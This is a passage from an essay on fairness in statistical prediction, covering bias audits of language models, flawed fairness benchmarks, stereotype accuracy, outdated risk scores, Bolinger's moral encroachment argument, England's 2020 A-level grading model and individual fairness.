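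Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to remove bias first overcorrected and later improved. The evidence for overcorrection is weak because it comes from a single 2023 model. The researchers also switched off reasoning in the GPT-5 models and allowed only one-word answers, so the results may not apply to a tool that writes an assessment or ranks applicants.

Two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were in both this audit and the word test by Apsel and Jones. Both showed strongly stereotyped associations in the word test, but neither favoured white or male applicants in the audit. Word associations are therefore an unreliable guide to this kind of decision. The two findings may still be compatible, because models in the audit judged one applicant at a time, and GPT-4 showed its bias mainly when comparing people.

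An average gap near zero can also hide many pairs in which the model treats the two applicants differently. Llama 3.1 8B gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs. It favoured Black names by 3.01 points overall, but the figures imply that it preferred the white-named applicant in about 1,460 of them. If those pairs had split evenly, the gap would have been zero, but the two applicants would still have received different answers in about one pair in seven.

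In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) found this sort of instability in CV summaries. They had four models write almost a million summaries of the same invented CVs under names that suggested eight combinations of race and gender. Each summary had three factual sentences and one assessing how well the applicant suited the job. They also ran every case twice with the same name to see how much the wording varied by chance.

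When the name changed, the facts in the summaries stayed mostly the same, and the average tone hardly differed between groups. But the assessments varied in a small share of cases, especially in models with downloadable weights. When another language model made hiring decisions from the summaries, these differences affected its decisions without consistently favouring any group. An audit that compares only group averages would miss this, so an employer should also count how often changing the name changes the result for the same person.

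### Benchmarks that mistake what a stereotype is

Some benchmarks use sentences that are not stereotypes. *Identities are not Interchangeable* (Wang, 2025) describes a widely used benchmark that applies each of 16 known stereotypes to every group on its list. It therefore includes "Women should not be in the STEM fields", which is a real stereotype, and "Asians should not be in the STEM fields", which is close to the opposite of one. Sentences like the second can make a model look fair because it rejects claims that few people would make. A benchmark built this way can also leave out insults that work only against particular groups, such as expressing surprise that a Black person is "articulate".

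Other benchmarks penalise a model for recognising a difference that matters. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that a model could get a perfect score on 32 of them by ignoring group differences. Yet American law lets a synagogue consider religion when it hires a director to plan its policies, and a shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap.

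Wang and colleagues separate questions of fact, such as what the law allows, from questions of value, such as whether an occupation should try to recruit more Black Americans. They also criticise tests that leave the aim unclear. For example, a tester cannot mark a model's completion of "The woman worked as..." without deciding whether it should describe the world as it is or as it should be.

One test has eight sets of 2,000 questions. In half of each set, the right answer treats the groups differently, and in the other half it treats them the same. A model that always chose equal treatment would get only half the questions right. Results from ten models showed that doing well on existing fairness tests did not guarantee recognising relevant differences between groups, and that common methods of reducing bias could make models worse at recognising them.

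A model may fail a test partly because of how the question was worded. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that models can often recognise relevant differences between groups, but default to equal treatment when they have to identify a difference and decide what follows from it in one step. Separating the two tasks improved results across four benchmarks and ten models. An employer should therefore test a model with the same instructions the model will be given in actual use.

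### Choosing a set of tests

No single test is enough, because a model can pass one and fail another. The tests also do not measure how often a model is wrong about each group, which requires comparing its predictions with real outcomes.

| Test | What it can detect | What a clean result does not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the group from the features | Features that reveal the group | That no rare phrase acts as a proxy |
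| Compare similar applicants | Different scores for people with similar files | That the matched features are fair or mean the same in each group |
| Change the group in one file | Direct use of the label or signal changed | That the model ignores other signals, such as postcode |
| Estimate the pull towards an exemplar | A gap in the data that stereotyping could explain | That the data are free of other distortions, such as a penalty hidden by a real difference |
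| Question benchmark | Openly stereotyped answers | That the model's associations and decisions are unbiased |
| Word association | Stereotyped links between groups and words | That its decisions are fair, or that other tasks would not reveal the links |
| Paired decisions | Stereotyped choices between two people | That it is fair in jobs or situations outside the test |
| CVs with different names | An average preference for one group's names | That names never change individual results, or that the model ignores other signals |
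| Difference-awareness questions | Failure to recognise relevant group differences | That the model will use group differences fairly at work |

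## Judging whether an accurate generalisation is good enough evidence

Suppose the employer has checked its records and tested its model, and the ten-point gap between groups A and B is real. The strongest defence of using group membership in predictions is that the generalisation is true and ignoring it makes the predictions worse.

The hiring example shows how much worse. If the employer deletes the group label and has no proxy for it, the program fits one line for everybody:

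prediction = 55 + 0.68 × (earlier rating − 55)

An applicant rated 70 then gets 65.2, whichever group she is in. But members of A with that rating perform at 66 on average, and members of B at 62. The program therefore overrates the applicant from B by 3.2 points and underrates the one from A by 0.8. Across all applicants, the typical error rises from 4.9 to 5.2 points, and it would rise further if the earlier rating were less reliable. Psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect.

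### The dispute over accuracy

Jussim argues in *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects* that the evidence contradicts the many psychologists who have treated stereotypes as mistakes. He relies on more than 50 studies that compare people's beliefs about groups with sources such as census data. For example, a class of 30 students might estimate the college graduation rates of five groups. The correlation between the class's average estimates and the real rates measures the accuracy of the shared stereotype, and each student's own correlation measures the accuracy of a personal one. Jussim reports that nearly all the correlations for shared stereotypes exceed 0.50, as do about half of those for personal ones. Fewer than 5 per cent of effects in social psychology are that large.

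A high correlation shows that people's estimates rise and fall with the facts, but the estimates may still be far off. If three groups graduate at rates of 20, 30 and 40 per cent and someone guesses 40, 60 and 80, the correlation is a perfect 1, though every guess is double the true rate. *Gender stereotypes are often accurate but vary in magnitude* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a review of nearly 50 years of studies, which found that people correctly say which sex scores higher on a trait about 85 per cent of the time. That figure has a similar limit, because it doesn't measure how accurately people judge the size of the difference.

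Some stereotypes fail even by these standards. Jussim accepts that beliefs about national character often don't match personality tests, and that people generally exaggerate political differences. Puddifoot, in *Stereotyping*, cites surveys in which people overestimated the share of violent crime that Black people commit. In another study, 95 per cent of people asked to picture a drug user imagined a Black person, although Black and white Americans use drugs at roughly the same rate.

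The psychologists Bian and Cimpian object that Jussim's studies measure the wrong kind of belief. Participants give statistical estimates, but Bian and Cimpian think that people mostly reason about groups with generics, such as "women are cautious", which depend only loosely on numbers. People accept a generic on little evidence, but when they hear an unfamiliar one, they usually assume that more than 90 per cent of the group has the trait. In one study, people's agreement with a generic predicted their expectations of a new member of a category better than their percentage estimates did.

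Jussim replies that Bian and Cimpian have no data on how many stereotypes are generics. Someone can agree that Alaska is cold without believing that it is freezing there every day. He adds that if people had no grasp of frequencies, their estimates would hardly correlate with the facts.

Both sides could be right, since a person may give a good estimate when asked for a percentage and still rely on the generic when meeting somebody. The dispute matters more for a language model, whose training text is full of generics, than for a scoring model, which calculates frequencies from its records and doesn't depend on the public's guesses. Jussim's studies don't show that the associations a language model learns are accurate.

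Jussim says that only a handful of studies have tested whether an accurate stereotype improves judgements of individuals. Most found an improvement, but he considers them too few to support a general conclusion.

### True stereotypes and wrong judgements

Jussim and his colleagues hold that an accurate stereotype helps when information about the individual is ambiguous. If a woman in Alaska and a woman in New York both say it is cold today, the listener should guess that Alaska is colder. Puddifoot's multifactorial view adds further conditions to accuracy. The stereotype must come to mind only when it is relevant, and the person using it must weigh it against the facts of the case without distorting them.

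*Stereotypes, Epistemic Dilemmas and Epistemic Dispositions* illustrates how an accurate stereotype can lead to error with the case of Alexandra Wilson, a Black British barrister whom people at court have repeatedly mistaken for a defendant. Women and ethnic minorities are underrepresented among British barristers, so a stereotype of barristers as white men reflects reality. But the paper argues that someone who holds this stereotype may remember a Black woman's slips in court better than her successes, and blame the slips on her ability when she was short of time. Ignoring the pattern also risks error, because it would be base-rate neglect.

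Madva (2022), in *From Falsehood to Truth, and From Truth to Error*, discusses Puddifoot's example of a doctor who knows that heart disease is more common in men and may therefore discount a woman's symptoms. In Britain, women are 50 per cent more likely than men to get a wrong diagnosis after a heart attack, though this figure does not show how many of the errors come from the stereotype. Madva suspects that some "true" stereotypes mislead because they aren't accurate enough. If 10 per cent of one group and 9 per cent of another are open-minded, someone who knows only that the second group is less open-minded has a true belief but is badly informed.

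A scoring model does not forget an applicant's successes, and the formula in the hiring example balances group and individual correctly if its figures are right. The trouble can return when a person uses the result. Suppose a manager sees the prediction of 62 for an applicant from group B, remembers that B averages 50, and applies the same correction again:

0.6 × 62 + 0.4 × 50 = 57.2

This is 4.8 points too low, a bigger error than the 3.2 points from ignoring her group. The manager made the judgement less accurate by counting a true generalisation twice, so employers should tell managers which factors the score already includes.

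### A repealed lending rule

A generalisation can also be true of the past but a bad guide to the present. In *Beyond accuracy*, Munton (2019) distinguishes a statistic's accuracy from its projectibility, which is whether people can rightly extend it to new cases or changed conditions. Munton argues that anyone who believes a statistic also has an implicit picture of the circumstances in which it holds. If the statistic is right but the picture is wrong, the person will make mistakes when applying the statistic elsewhere. The same problem affects statistics that are not about social groups. Stegenga points out that a hundred tosses of a coin are a good guide to how it tends to land, but the share of nickels among the coins in his pocket is poor evidence of any tendency for coins there to be nickels.

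Suppose a law used to limit members of group B to one-year loans, while members of group A borrowed for three years. Everyone borrowed £3,600, so, ignoring interest, members of B had to repay £300 a month and members of A £100. In each group, 90 per cent can keep up payments of £100, but only 75 per cent can manage £300. The lender's records therefore show, accurately, that 90 per cent of A and 75 per cent of B repaid.

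The government then repeals the law, and everyone borrows for three years. Members of B would now repay 90 per cent of the time, but a model trained on the old records may still predict 75 per cent. If the lender requires 80 per cent, it will reject every applicant from B, even though 900 out of every 1,000 would have repaid.

Adding the length of the loan to the records might not help. All the one-year loans went to B and all the three-year loans to A, so a program can attach the 15-point gap to either feature:

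| Feature that carries the gap | Prediction for B under the old law | Prediction for B after repeal |
|---|---|---|
| Group | 75% | 75% |
| Length of loan | 75% | 90% |

Both versions fit the past equally well, and no test on records from the same years could tell them apart. The lender needs other evidence, such as records from a country without the law, or the results of some new loans to members of B. It won't make those loans if it follows the version that rejects members of B. It also shouldn't assume that the gap closed on the day of the repeal, because people who defaulted under the old law may still be in debt.

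Emerick and Hildebrand, in *Inductive Reasoning Involving Social Kinds*, base their requirements on similar ideas. Heated copper expands under almost any conditions, but patterns among social groups depend on laws and customs that change. Before basing a policy on such a pattern, policymakers should be able to explain it, check that the conditions behind it still hold, and consider how the policy might change people's behaviour. Acting on a belief can help make it true. If parents think that girls need less food than boys and feed them less, the girls may grow up smaller and so need less.

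A lender will rarely have a full explanation of a repayment gap, and Emerick and Hildebrand accept a rough one. If the lender knew only that members of B had to pay three times as much each month, it would know to check its model after the repeal.

Differences between countries raise the same problem. Northwestern University's *Gender stereotypes reflect the division of labor between women and men* (2026) reports that the stereotype that women are more caring than men is stronger in countries where women are more concentrated in jobs such as teaching. A language model trained mainly on text from one country may therefore apply associations that fit another country less well.

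### Risk scores for a later generation

Courts have used risk scores after conditions changed. In *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023) trained models on people from Chicago born between 1979 and 1988 to predict arrests between the ages of 17 and 24, then applied them to people born in the mid-1990s. The models overpredicted the younger group's chance of arrest by up to nearly 90 per cent, which is equivalent to predicting almost 38 arrests for every 20 that happened.

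The older group had grown up with high crime and the war on drugs, and the younger one with falling crime and different policing. The link between arrest and risk factors such as childhood poverty had also changed. According to Harvard University's *How social change brings bias to predictive models used in criminal justice*, the models overpredicted arrests for every racial group. A test that only compared racial groups could therefore miss the problem, because the models might be wrong about all of them to a similar degree.

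The damage depends partly on how a court uses the score. *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories* distinguishes errors in the overall level of offending from errors in how people rank within their generation. If only the level has fallen, a programme that offers help to the riskiest tenth will still pick the right people, but a court that detains everyone above a fixed probability will detain too many. If the risk factors have changed in importance, the ranking may be wrong too.

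New York City's pretrial agency used a tool developed in 2003 without updating it until 2020. In *Danger Ahead*, Koepke and Robinson note that many places adopted tools built on historical data while all fifty states were changing their pretrial systems. A reform can make the old data a worse guide, for instance if courts start reminding defendants of their hearing dates and fewer people miss them.

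In Chicago, fewer than 1 per cent of released defendants whom a tool had flagged as high risk for violence were then charged with a new violent crime. The Appeal's *How a tool to help judges may be leading them astray* reports that this was less than a tenth of the rate in the tool's training documents. The figure covers only people whom judges released, so some of the difference could be due to judges keeping the most dangerous defendants in jail.

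### The Cosmos Club

Suppose the statistic is accurate and conditions haven't changed. Bolinger argues in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations* that a high probability may still not justify treating something as true. Her main example is John Hope Franklin, a Black historian who hosted a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington the night before he was to receive the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A woman at the club handed him her coat check ticket and ordered him to bring her coat. Franklin was one of very few Black members, and nearly all the many attendants were Black, so a Black man there was very likely to be an attendant.

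Bolinger distinguishes credence, a degree of confidence, from acceptance. People who accept something take it for granted, stop looking for evidence and act as if they were certain. She tests whether a probability is high enough for acceptance by asking whether being certain would change the best action.

Suppose the woman is 95 per cent sure that Franklin is an attendant. Say that getting her coat sooner is worth 1 and that the harm of ordering a fellow member about is 30. Handing him the ticket is then worth

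0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 30 = −0.55

so she should wait for someone in uniform. If she were certain, it would be worth 1 and she should hand the ticket over. The remaining 5 per cent changes the best choice, so she isn't entitled to ignore it. If the harm were below 19, she would be.

Bolinger's argument supports a 30 even though one such mistake might seem too minor for that number. Many people make the same mistake about Franklin, she argues, because his race is visible and permanent and the stereotype is common. Together, these mistakes deny Black people chances to be recognised as having authority, which limits their careers. She argues that the woman has a stronger reason to avoid adding to this pattern than to avoid an isolated insult.

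The same reasoning applies to a puzzle about legal evidence. Suppose a company with blue buses runs 90 per cent of the buses in a town, and a rival with green buses runs the rest. If courts relied on those shares alone to decide who had caused 100 accidents, the blue company would pay for all 100, including ten it didn't cause. Now suppose the companies are the same size and courts rely on witnesses who identify the colour correctly 80 per cent of the time. The courts would make 20 mistakes, but each company would be wrongly blamed for ten accidents. Bolinger thinks this difference helps to explain why a witness seems to provide better grounds for a verdict, even though the statistic is more often right.

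Suppose ten employers use unrelated tests, and each test wrongly rejects a capable applicant one time in three. The chance that all ten reject her is about one in 59,000. If all ten instead reject everyone from group B with a rating of 70, they will all reject a capable applicant from that group with that rating.

Bolinger allows people to act on a statistic when they will discover a mistake before it does harm. For example, if all attendants wear nameplates, a guest who wants a drink may walk towards a man who is probably an attendant, because the guest will see whether he has a nameplate before speaking. By the same reasoning, a lender could use a score to decide whose documents to check first, even if the score would not justify refusing a loan.

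She also questions whether the woman's evidence was as good as it looked. Franklin was a Black man at the club, but he was also a man in a suit, and the attendants wore uniforms. Each description puts him in a group with a different share of attendants.

### Whether moral stakes change the evidence

Moral encroachment is the view that moral considerations can affect what it is rational to believe. Its opponents think that only considerations bearing on the truth should count. In *Morality Does Not Encroach*, Goodsell and Hawthorne (2024) argue that the woman's belief may have been reasonable and that the main wrong was her behaviour. They imagine a union organiser at a similar club who makes the same assumption about a member on the same kind of evidence, but who introduces herself politely, hoping to help him join a union. It is far from clear that she has wronged him, although her belief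 is just as false and stereotyped as the first woman's.

Many philosophers don't count moral reasons as evidence, and an extreme example shows why. If a bomb will explode when you come to believe that someone owns an even number of cars, you have an excellent moral reason not to believe it, but you have learned nothing about how many cars they own. Bolinger excludes threats and bribes of this kind and considers only the bad consequences of acting on a belief that turns out to be false.

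In *Belief, credence, and moral encroachment*, Fritz and Jackson (2020) raise a further problem for philosophers who think that a belief can wrong someone even if nobody acts on it. They argue that if this makes beliefs irrational, it should make degrees of confidence irrational too. But lowering confidence for moral reasons leads to contradictions. Suppose the woman knows that 19 of the 20 Black men at the club are attendants, but lowers her confidence about each man to 80 per cent. She would then expect 16 attendants, although she knows there are 19.

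Bolinger mostly avoids this difficulty because she usually lets people be as confident as well-founded statistics warrant, and restricts only what they take for granted. Both sides can therefore agree that the woman should not have handed over her ticket. They disagree about whether her reasoning was at fault or only her conduct, but that disagreement matters little to an employer deciding how to use a score.

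### Reporting a probability and acting on it

Reporting a 95 per cent probability is not the same as taking something for granted in Bolinger's sense, and a model's user can still look for more evidence. The Prindle Institute's *Stereotyping and Statistical Generalization* makes a similar point about a judge who assumed that Bryan Stevenson, a Black lawyer, was the defendant. Even if statistics had made this likely, the judge acted as though he knew it.

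In the hiring example, the model could report that an applicant from group B with a rating of 70 has about a one-in-three chance of performing at 64 or better. The employer could then ask for a second rating. If it is as reliable as the first and its errors are unrelated, the weight on the group average falls from 0.4 to 0.25. Should the second rating also be 70, the prediction becomes

0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 50 = 65

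and she gets the job. An automatic cutoff at 64 would have rejected her after the first rating. With such a cutoff, the employer has decided in advance to act on the estimate as if no further evidence could matter, even if the software calculates a probability along the way.

Philosophers of science have a related dispute about inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 (quoted by the Prindle Institute) that scientists need to be surer of a hypothesis when a mistake would be more serious. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report probabilities and leave the decision to others. Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, sees the arguments over reoffending scores as a new version of this dispute, and concludes that the programs producing these scores involve values. *Reply to MacGillivray* points out that even a tentative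 prediction requires balancing being informative against avoiding error. Developers have to strike that balance when they decide, for example, whether a group has too few past cases for the model to score its members.

Reporting a probability also does not solve Munton's problem. If the lender's model still gives members of group B a 75 per cent chance of repayment after the repeal, that estimate is wrong even if nobody acts on it.

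## Judging whether people are treated as individuals

A person can be judged by what other people did even when the prediction is based on sound records and good evidence. School-leavers in England had reason to complain of this in August 2020, because their schools' past results limited the grades they could get.

### England's A-level grades in 2020

A-levels are exams that pupils usually take at 18, and English universities rely on them to choose students. In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams because of the coronavirus pandemic. It still wanted pupils to receive grades, with a similar spread to earlier years, and left the exams regulator, Ofqual, to work out how.

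In each subject, teachers submitted the grade they thought each pupil was most likely to get and the pupil's rank among classmates. Ofqual's *Executive summary* (2020) explains why Ofqual did not simply award the teachers' grades. Those grades would have raised the share of A\*s, the top grade, from 7.7 per cent in 2019 to 13.9 per cent. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how their pupils would do on a good day. Some schools had also been more optimistic than others, so pupils at cautious schools would have lost out.

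Ofqual therefore kept the rankings and used a statistical model to decide how many of each grade a school would get. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) gives the formula, which in words is:

predicted share = past share + r × (expected share this year − expected share in past years)

Each share counts the pupils with a given grade or better. The past share is what the school's own pupils achieved in the subject over the previous three years. The expected shares are what pupils with similar results in earlier exams achieved nationally, and r is the proportion of pupils whose earlier results Ofqual could trace. In Ofqual's example, 42.7 per cent of a school's past pupils had got a B or better. This year's pupils had done slightly better in earlier exams, so the prediction rose:

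42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3) = 47.5 per cent

The school had 35 pupils, so 17 of them would get a B or better. The top three in the ranking would get an A\*, the next five an A and the next nine a B. The pupil in last place would get a U, which is a fail. Ofqual then adjusted grade boundaries nationally, which could change the grades of pupils close to a boundary.

In a class of this size, the grade a teacher submitted for a pupil had no effect. The pupil's own earlier exam results counted only towards the prediction for the whole class. Suppose nobody at a school had got an A\* in a subject for three years, and 20 pupils much like their predecessors entered in 2020. The model would predict almost no A\*s, so the best pupil would normally get an A at most, however good she was.

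In small classes, Ofqual gave more weight to the teachers' grades, which were generous, because no model can reliably predict results for a handful of pupils. The share of pupils with an A or better was 19.7 percentage points above the statistical prediction in Latin, where small classes were common, and 0.4 points above it in mathematics, where they were rare. Compared with 2019, the share with an A or better rose by 4.7 points at fee-paying schools and by 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges. Differences in class size probably explain part of this gap.

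| Final grade compared with the teacher's | Share of 718,276 A-level grades |
|---|---|
| Higher | 2.2% |
| The same | 58.7% |
| One grade lower | 35.6% |
| Two grades lower | 3.3% |
| Three or more grades lower | 0.2% |

In about 281,000 cases, pupils received a lower grade than their teachers had submitted. Ofqual found no evidence of bias by sex or ethnicity, and its *Annex Q* (2020) reports similar adjustments across socio-economic groups. When Ofqual tested the model on 2019 results, the predicted grade was within one grade of the actual one for more than 90 per cent of pupils in 51 of 55 subjects.

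Ofqual withdrew the grades on 17 August, the week after pupils received them. In *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual*, Taylor (2020) apologised and announced that each pupil would get the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's. Research Live's *Using statistical models for exam results ‘impossible task', says Ofqual chair* quotes him as later saying that a "better" algorithm would not have made the results much more acceptable. After leaving Ofqual, he called the policy a "gross miscalculation" about acceptable ways to treat people, according to Schools Week's *Ex Ofqual chair gross miscalculation caused 2020 exams fiasco*.

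Public anger does not prove that the model was unfair, since people also dislike getting lower grades than they expected. But an able pupil at a school with poor results can complain that she had no part in her school's record, and Ofqual's figures on accuracy and bias don't address that complaint. Philosophers often describe it as an appeal to the right to be treated as an individual, and they disagree about what the right requires.

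### A ban on generalising

On the simplest reading, treating people as individuals means never judging them by their group. Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, tests this on a real case. In 1965 the managers of Dewey's, a lunch counter in Philadelphia, told staff not to serve rowdy young gay customers, and the staff began turning away anyone who looked gay. More than 150 people joined a sit-in, and a gay rights group handed out leaflets asking Dewey's to look at how each person behaved. Even if young gay customers had been rowdier than others on average, staff should have refused only those who caused trouble.

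A ban on generalising would rightly rule out what happened at Dewey's, but it would also rule out harmless behaviour. In another of Beeghly's examples, a five-year-old who can't find her mother in a grocery shop sees someone in uniform and expects that person to help. The child does nothing wrong, even though she is judging a stranger by group membership.

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer writes that the general objection to statistically sound generalisations "may not even be plausible" (quoted in Beeghly). Judgements that people call individual also depend on generalisations. A teacher who reads a pupil's essays and expects an A relies on how earlier pupils with similar essays did in the exam. If the employer in the hiring example ignores groups and looks only at an applicant's earlier rating, it still gives that rating a weight of 0.68, which it learned from other people's records.

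A weaker rule would forbid treating people merely as examples of a type, with an attitude that resists new evidence. Beeghly replies that this rule would excuse too many people. The staff at Dewey's might have changed their minds about their gay customers if they had met them somewhere else, but they still wronged those customers at the lunch counter.

### Using all the relevant information

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposes a definition that allows some generalising. You treat someone as an individual if you take account of all the relevant information reasonably available to you, "statistical or non-statistical" (quoted in Beeghly). Ofqual's model fails this test in larger classes, because Ofqual had a teacher's grade for every pupil and earlier exam results for most, but used neither to decide which pupil got which grade.

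If the ten-point gap between groups A and B in the hiring example is real, an applicant's group is relevant information. Under the definition, an employer that uses this information treats her as an individual, but one that deletes it does not. This is surprising because many people who ask to be treated as individuals want their group to be ignored.

More personal treatment can also be worse or less equal, as Lippert-Rasmussen himself points out (reported in Jorgensen). Suppose two men commit the same burglary, and a court that considers only the crime gives each two years in prison. Another court also considers how often people like each man reoffended, and gives one man one year and the other four. The second court uses more information about each man, but it no longer punishes the same crime equally. Ofqual could defend its model in a similar way, because relying on teachers' grades would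 have rewarded pupils whose schools graded optimistically.

Beeghly objects that the definition excuses people who can't easily learn more. She imagines a man who passes a gay rights protest on a bus and thinks the protesters are degenerates. He grew up in a sect that kept other views from him, and he can't get off the bus to talk to anyone. He may be using all the information reasonably available to him, but his judgement is still wrong. An employer could use the same excuse by arguing that finding out more about applicants would cost too much.

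She also argues that the definition does not explain why ignoring information about a person is a moral failing. Someone who misjudges a cup because she didn't look at it properly has not wronged the cup. The explanation has to come from something owed to people but not to cups, such as respect.

### Giving weight to a person's choices

Benjamin Eidelson, whom Beeghly quotes, defines treating someone as an individual in terms of respect for her autonomy, meaning her ability to direct her own life. The person judging her must give reasonable weight to evidence of how she has used her autonomy, if that evidence is relevant and reasonably available. Judgements about her choices must also not disparage her ability to make them.

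A model can partly meet the condition about evidence. In the hiring example, an applicant's earlier rating partly reflects how hard she chose to work, and the model gives that rating a weight of 0.6. This weight makes the predictions as accurate as possible, but it is unclear from Eidelson's definition whether the most accurate weight is always reasonable.

A model can also misuse evidence of a choice. A woman who captains a women's chess club has chosen to put effort into something, but Amazon's recruiting tool marked down CVs that mentioned such clubs. An employer should therefore check both whether a model uses a record of someone's choices and how that record changes the score. Ofqual's model gave pupils' choices too little weight. A pupil who worked hard could overtake her classmates in the ranking, but her work could hardly change the number of top grades available to her class.

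Whether a prediction disparages someone's ability to choose depends mostly on how the person using it interprets it. In one of Beeghly's examples, somebody expects a woman at a party to pick up a baby because he thinks biology makes women love babies. He is treating her as if she had no say. If he expects it only because women often pick up babies, he still treats it as her choice. Similarly, a 70 per cent chance of reoffending is compatible with a prisoner's freedom to stay out of trouble, so a judge who takes it to mean that the prisoner can't help reoffending is adding an assumption.

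The legal philosopher Antony Duff applies respect for autonomy more strictly. In his view, nobody may regard a person as criminally dangerous until that person's own crimes have shown it (quoted in Jorgensen). Jorgensen replies that such a presumption can't explain what is wrong with using risk scores in sentencing, because the court has already established guilt by then.

Beeghly concludes that the man on the bus could also satisfy both of Eidelson's conditions and still stereotype the protesters wrongfully. The man has no evidence about how they have lived, and he may believe that they freely chose to be what he calls degenerates.

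### A fair share of the law's burdens

Jorgensen argues that in criminal law, the right to be treated as an individual is a right to a fair share of the law's benefits and burdens. Suppose police search a law-abiding man more often because many of his neighbours commit crimes. The searches may make the city safer on average, but his neighbours' crimes do not weaken his own claim to be left alone.

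She would let the criminal justice system use a feature to predict crime only if it meets three conditions:

- **Control:** people can avoid having the feature through their own choices.
- **Transparency:** the public knows that the system uses it, and understands the basis for decisions well enough to criticise them.
- **Burdens:** if it imposes extra costs that people can't avoid, the benefits to those same people outweigh the costs.

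These conditions exclude age, race and sex. They also exclude neighbourhood, income, education, previous contact with the police and friends' arrest records. Jorgensen regards this second group as signs of distributive injustice, an unfair distribution of things like money and schooling. Using them would place further burdens on people who already have less than their fair share. She concludes that the right rules out the most common tools for setting bail and predicting street crime.

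The same reasoning counts against some practices that involve no prediction. American courts often let defendants go home before trial if they pay bail, typically $10,000. People who stay in jail because they can't pay have a median income of about $15,000 a year, so bail burdens the poor most.

One objection is that criminals will change their behaviour to fool a model if they know how it works. Jorgensen answers that this does harm only when they can easily change the feature the model uses and still commit the crime. If a would-be bomber avoids buying large amounts of ammonium nitrate fertiliser because he knows the police look for such purchases, he will find it harder to build a bomb. She also doubts that courts need models too complicated to explain. COMPAS can use up to 137 features, but a simple formula with seven features predicted re-arrest about as well.

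A bigger drawback is that the features Jorgensen allows may predict very little, which she accepts. She thinks that predicting a particular street crime rarely justifies the harm to people whom the model wrongly flags, because most such crimes do limited damage and the worst, such as murder, are too hard to predict. Her argument is more convincing for car theft than for a defendant who has threatened his partner, where even a weak warning might save a life. Judges without a score may also rely on a defendant's age and neighbourhood. Jorgensen's objection would apply to them, but their reasoning is harder to inspect than a list of features.

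She sees more room for prediction in white-collar crime, such as financial fraud and wage theft. These offences are easier to predict, and each one has more victims. The people who commit them are mostly well off, so extra scrutiny is usually little more than a nuisance. She also thinks the case against keeping the features secret is much weaker here, because these people are less likely to belong to a disadvantaged group.

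Although Jorgensen writes about criminal law, her conditions explain the A-level complaint better than the other readings. A pupil could not change the results of people who had left her school. When she chose the school, nobody could have told her that those results would limit her grade. Keeping grades in line with earlier years helped universities compare applicants, but it did little for a pupil who lost her university place because of it. All this would be true even if the model had been right about most pupils.

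### Beeghly's pluralism

Beeghly's examples are a problem for the view that stereotyping is wrong only when it fails to treat someone as an individual. If that failure is defined strictly, the stereotyping in the lost child example wrongly counts as unfair, and if it is defined more carefully, the stereotyping in the example of the man on the bus wrongly counts as acceptable. In her 2018 paper, she concludes that the objection applies to only some wrongful stereotyping and always depends on a deeper objection, such as disrespect.

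Her 2025 book lists several things that can make stereotyping wrong, including prejudice, harm, disrespect, inequality and loss of freedom. They tend to occur together, but none of them is present in every case. On this view, known as pluralism, the man on the bus is at fault because he is prejudiced. Pluralism can also explain how Ofqual wronged able pupils without being prejudiced, because its model treated them unequally and limited what they could do next.

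Puddifoot objects that pluralism gives people no way to settle a dispute. Suppose a politician stereotypes an opponent. Some supporters deny that the remark was disrespectful, and others say its benefits outweighed the disrespect. Beeghly allows that benefits can outweigh the wrongs. She relies heavily on the testimony of people who have experienced stereotyping, but Puddifoot doubts that such testimony would persuade either group.

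The same thing could happen in the hiring example. A rejected applicant from group B says the model treats her unequally, and the employer says the model predicts performance more accurately. Pluralism treats the inequality as a possible wrong but doesn't determine how much it should count. The definitions that pluralism replaces have a similar gap, because people can disagree about what information is "reasonably available" or what weight is "reasonable". An employer can still use Beeghly's list to look for objections before using a model, but will need other arguments to decide between them.

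### Similar scores for similar people

Computer scientists have tried to express a duty to individuals mathematically. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) begins with a weakness of rules that compare only groups. An employer could interview the same share of each group but deliberately choose weak candidates from group B. The interview rates would look fair, but strong candidates from B would have good reason to complain.

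Their alternative, now called individual fairness, requires a model to treat similar people similarly:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two people, and d(x, y) measures how different they are for the task. M(x) is the set of chances the model gives x, one for each possible outcome, and D measures how far apart two people's chances are. If the only outcomes are yes and no, D is the difference between their chances of a yes. Under the inequality, two people's chances may differ by no more than the people themselves differ for the task.

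A fixed cutoff breaks this rule. If the employer hires everyone with a prediction of at least 64, an applicant at 64 is certain to get a job, while one at 63.9 has no chance. The employer could comply by using a weighted lottery. Suppose it counts each point of difference between two applicants' predictions as a distance of 0.05, up to a maximum of 1. It could then raise an applicant's chance by 5 percentage points for each extra point of predicted performance, from zero at 54 to certainty at 74. An applicant predicted to perform at 62 would have a 40 per cent chance, and one at 66 would have a 60 per cent chance.

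Giving everyone the same chance would also satisfy the inequality, so Dwork and colleagues look for the one that best serves the decision-maker's aims of all the rules that satisfy it.

The result depends on how the employer measures similarity. Take one applicant from group A and one from group B, both with an earlier rating of 70:

| What the employer compares | Distance between the applicants | What the rule requires |
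|---|---|---|
| Earlier ratings (70 and 70) | 0 | Equal chances |
| Predicted performance, if the ten-point gap is real (66 and 62) | 0.2 | Chances no more than 20 points apart |
| Predicted performance, corrected for biased managers (66 and 72) | 0.3 | Chances no more than 30 points apart |

The inequality doesn't determine which comparison the employer should use. To choose, the employer has to decide whether the managers were fair and whether an applicant's group may count against her, which are the questions that led the employer to look for a fairness rule. The rule also doesn't determine which applicant should have the better chance when applicants differ.

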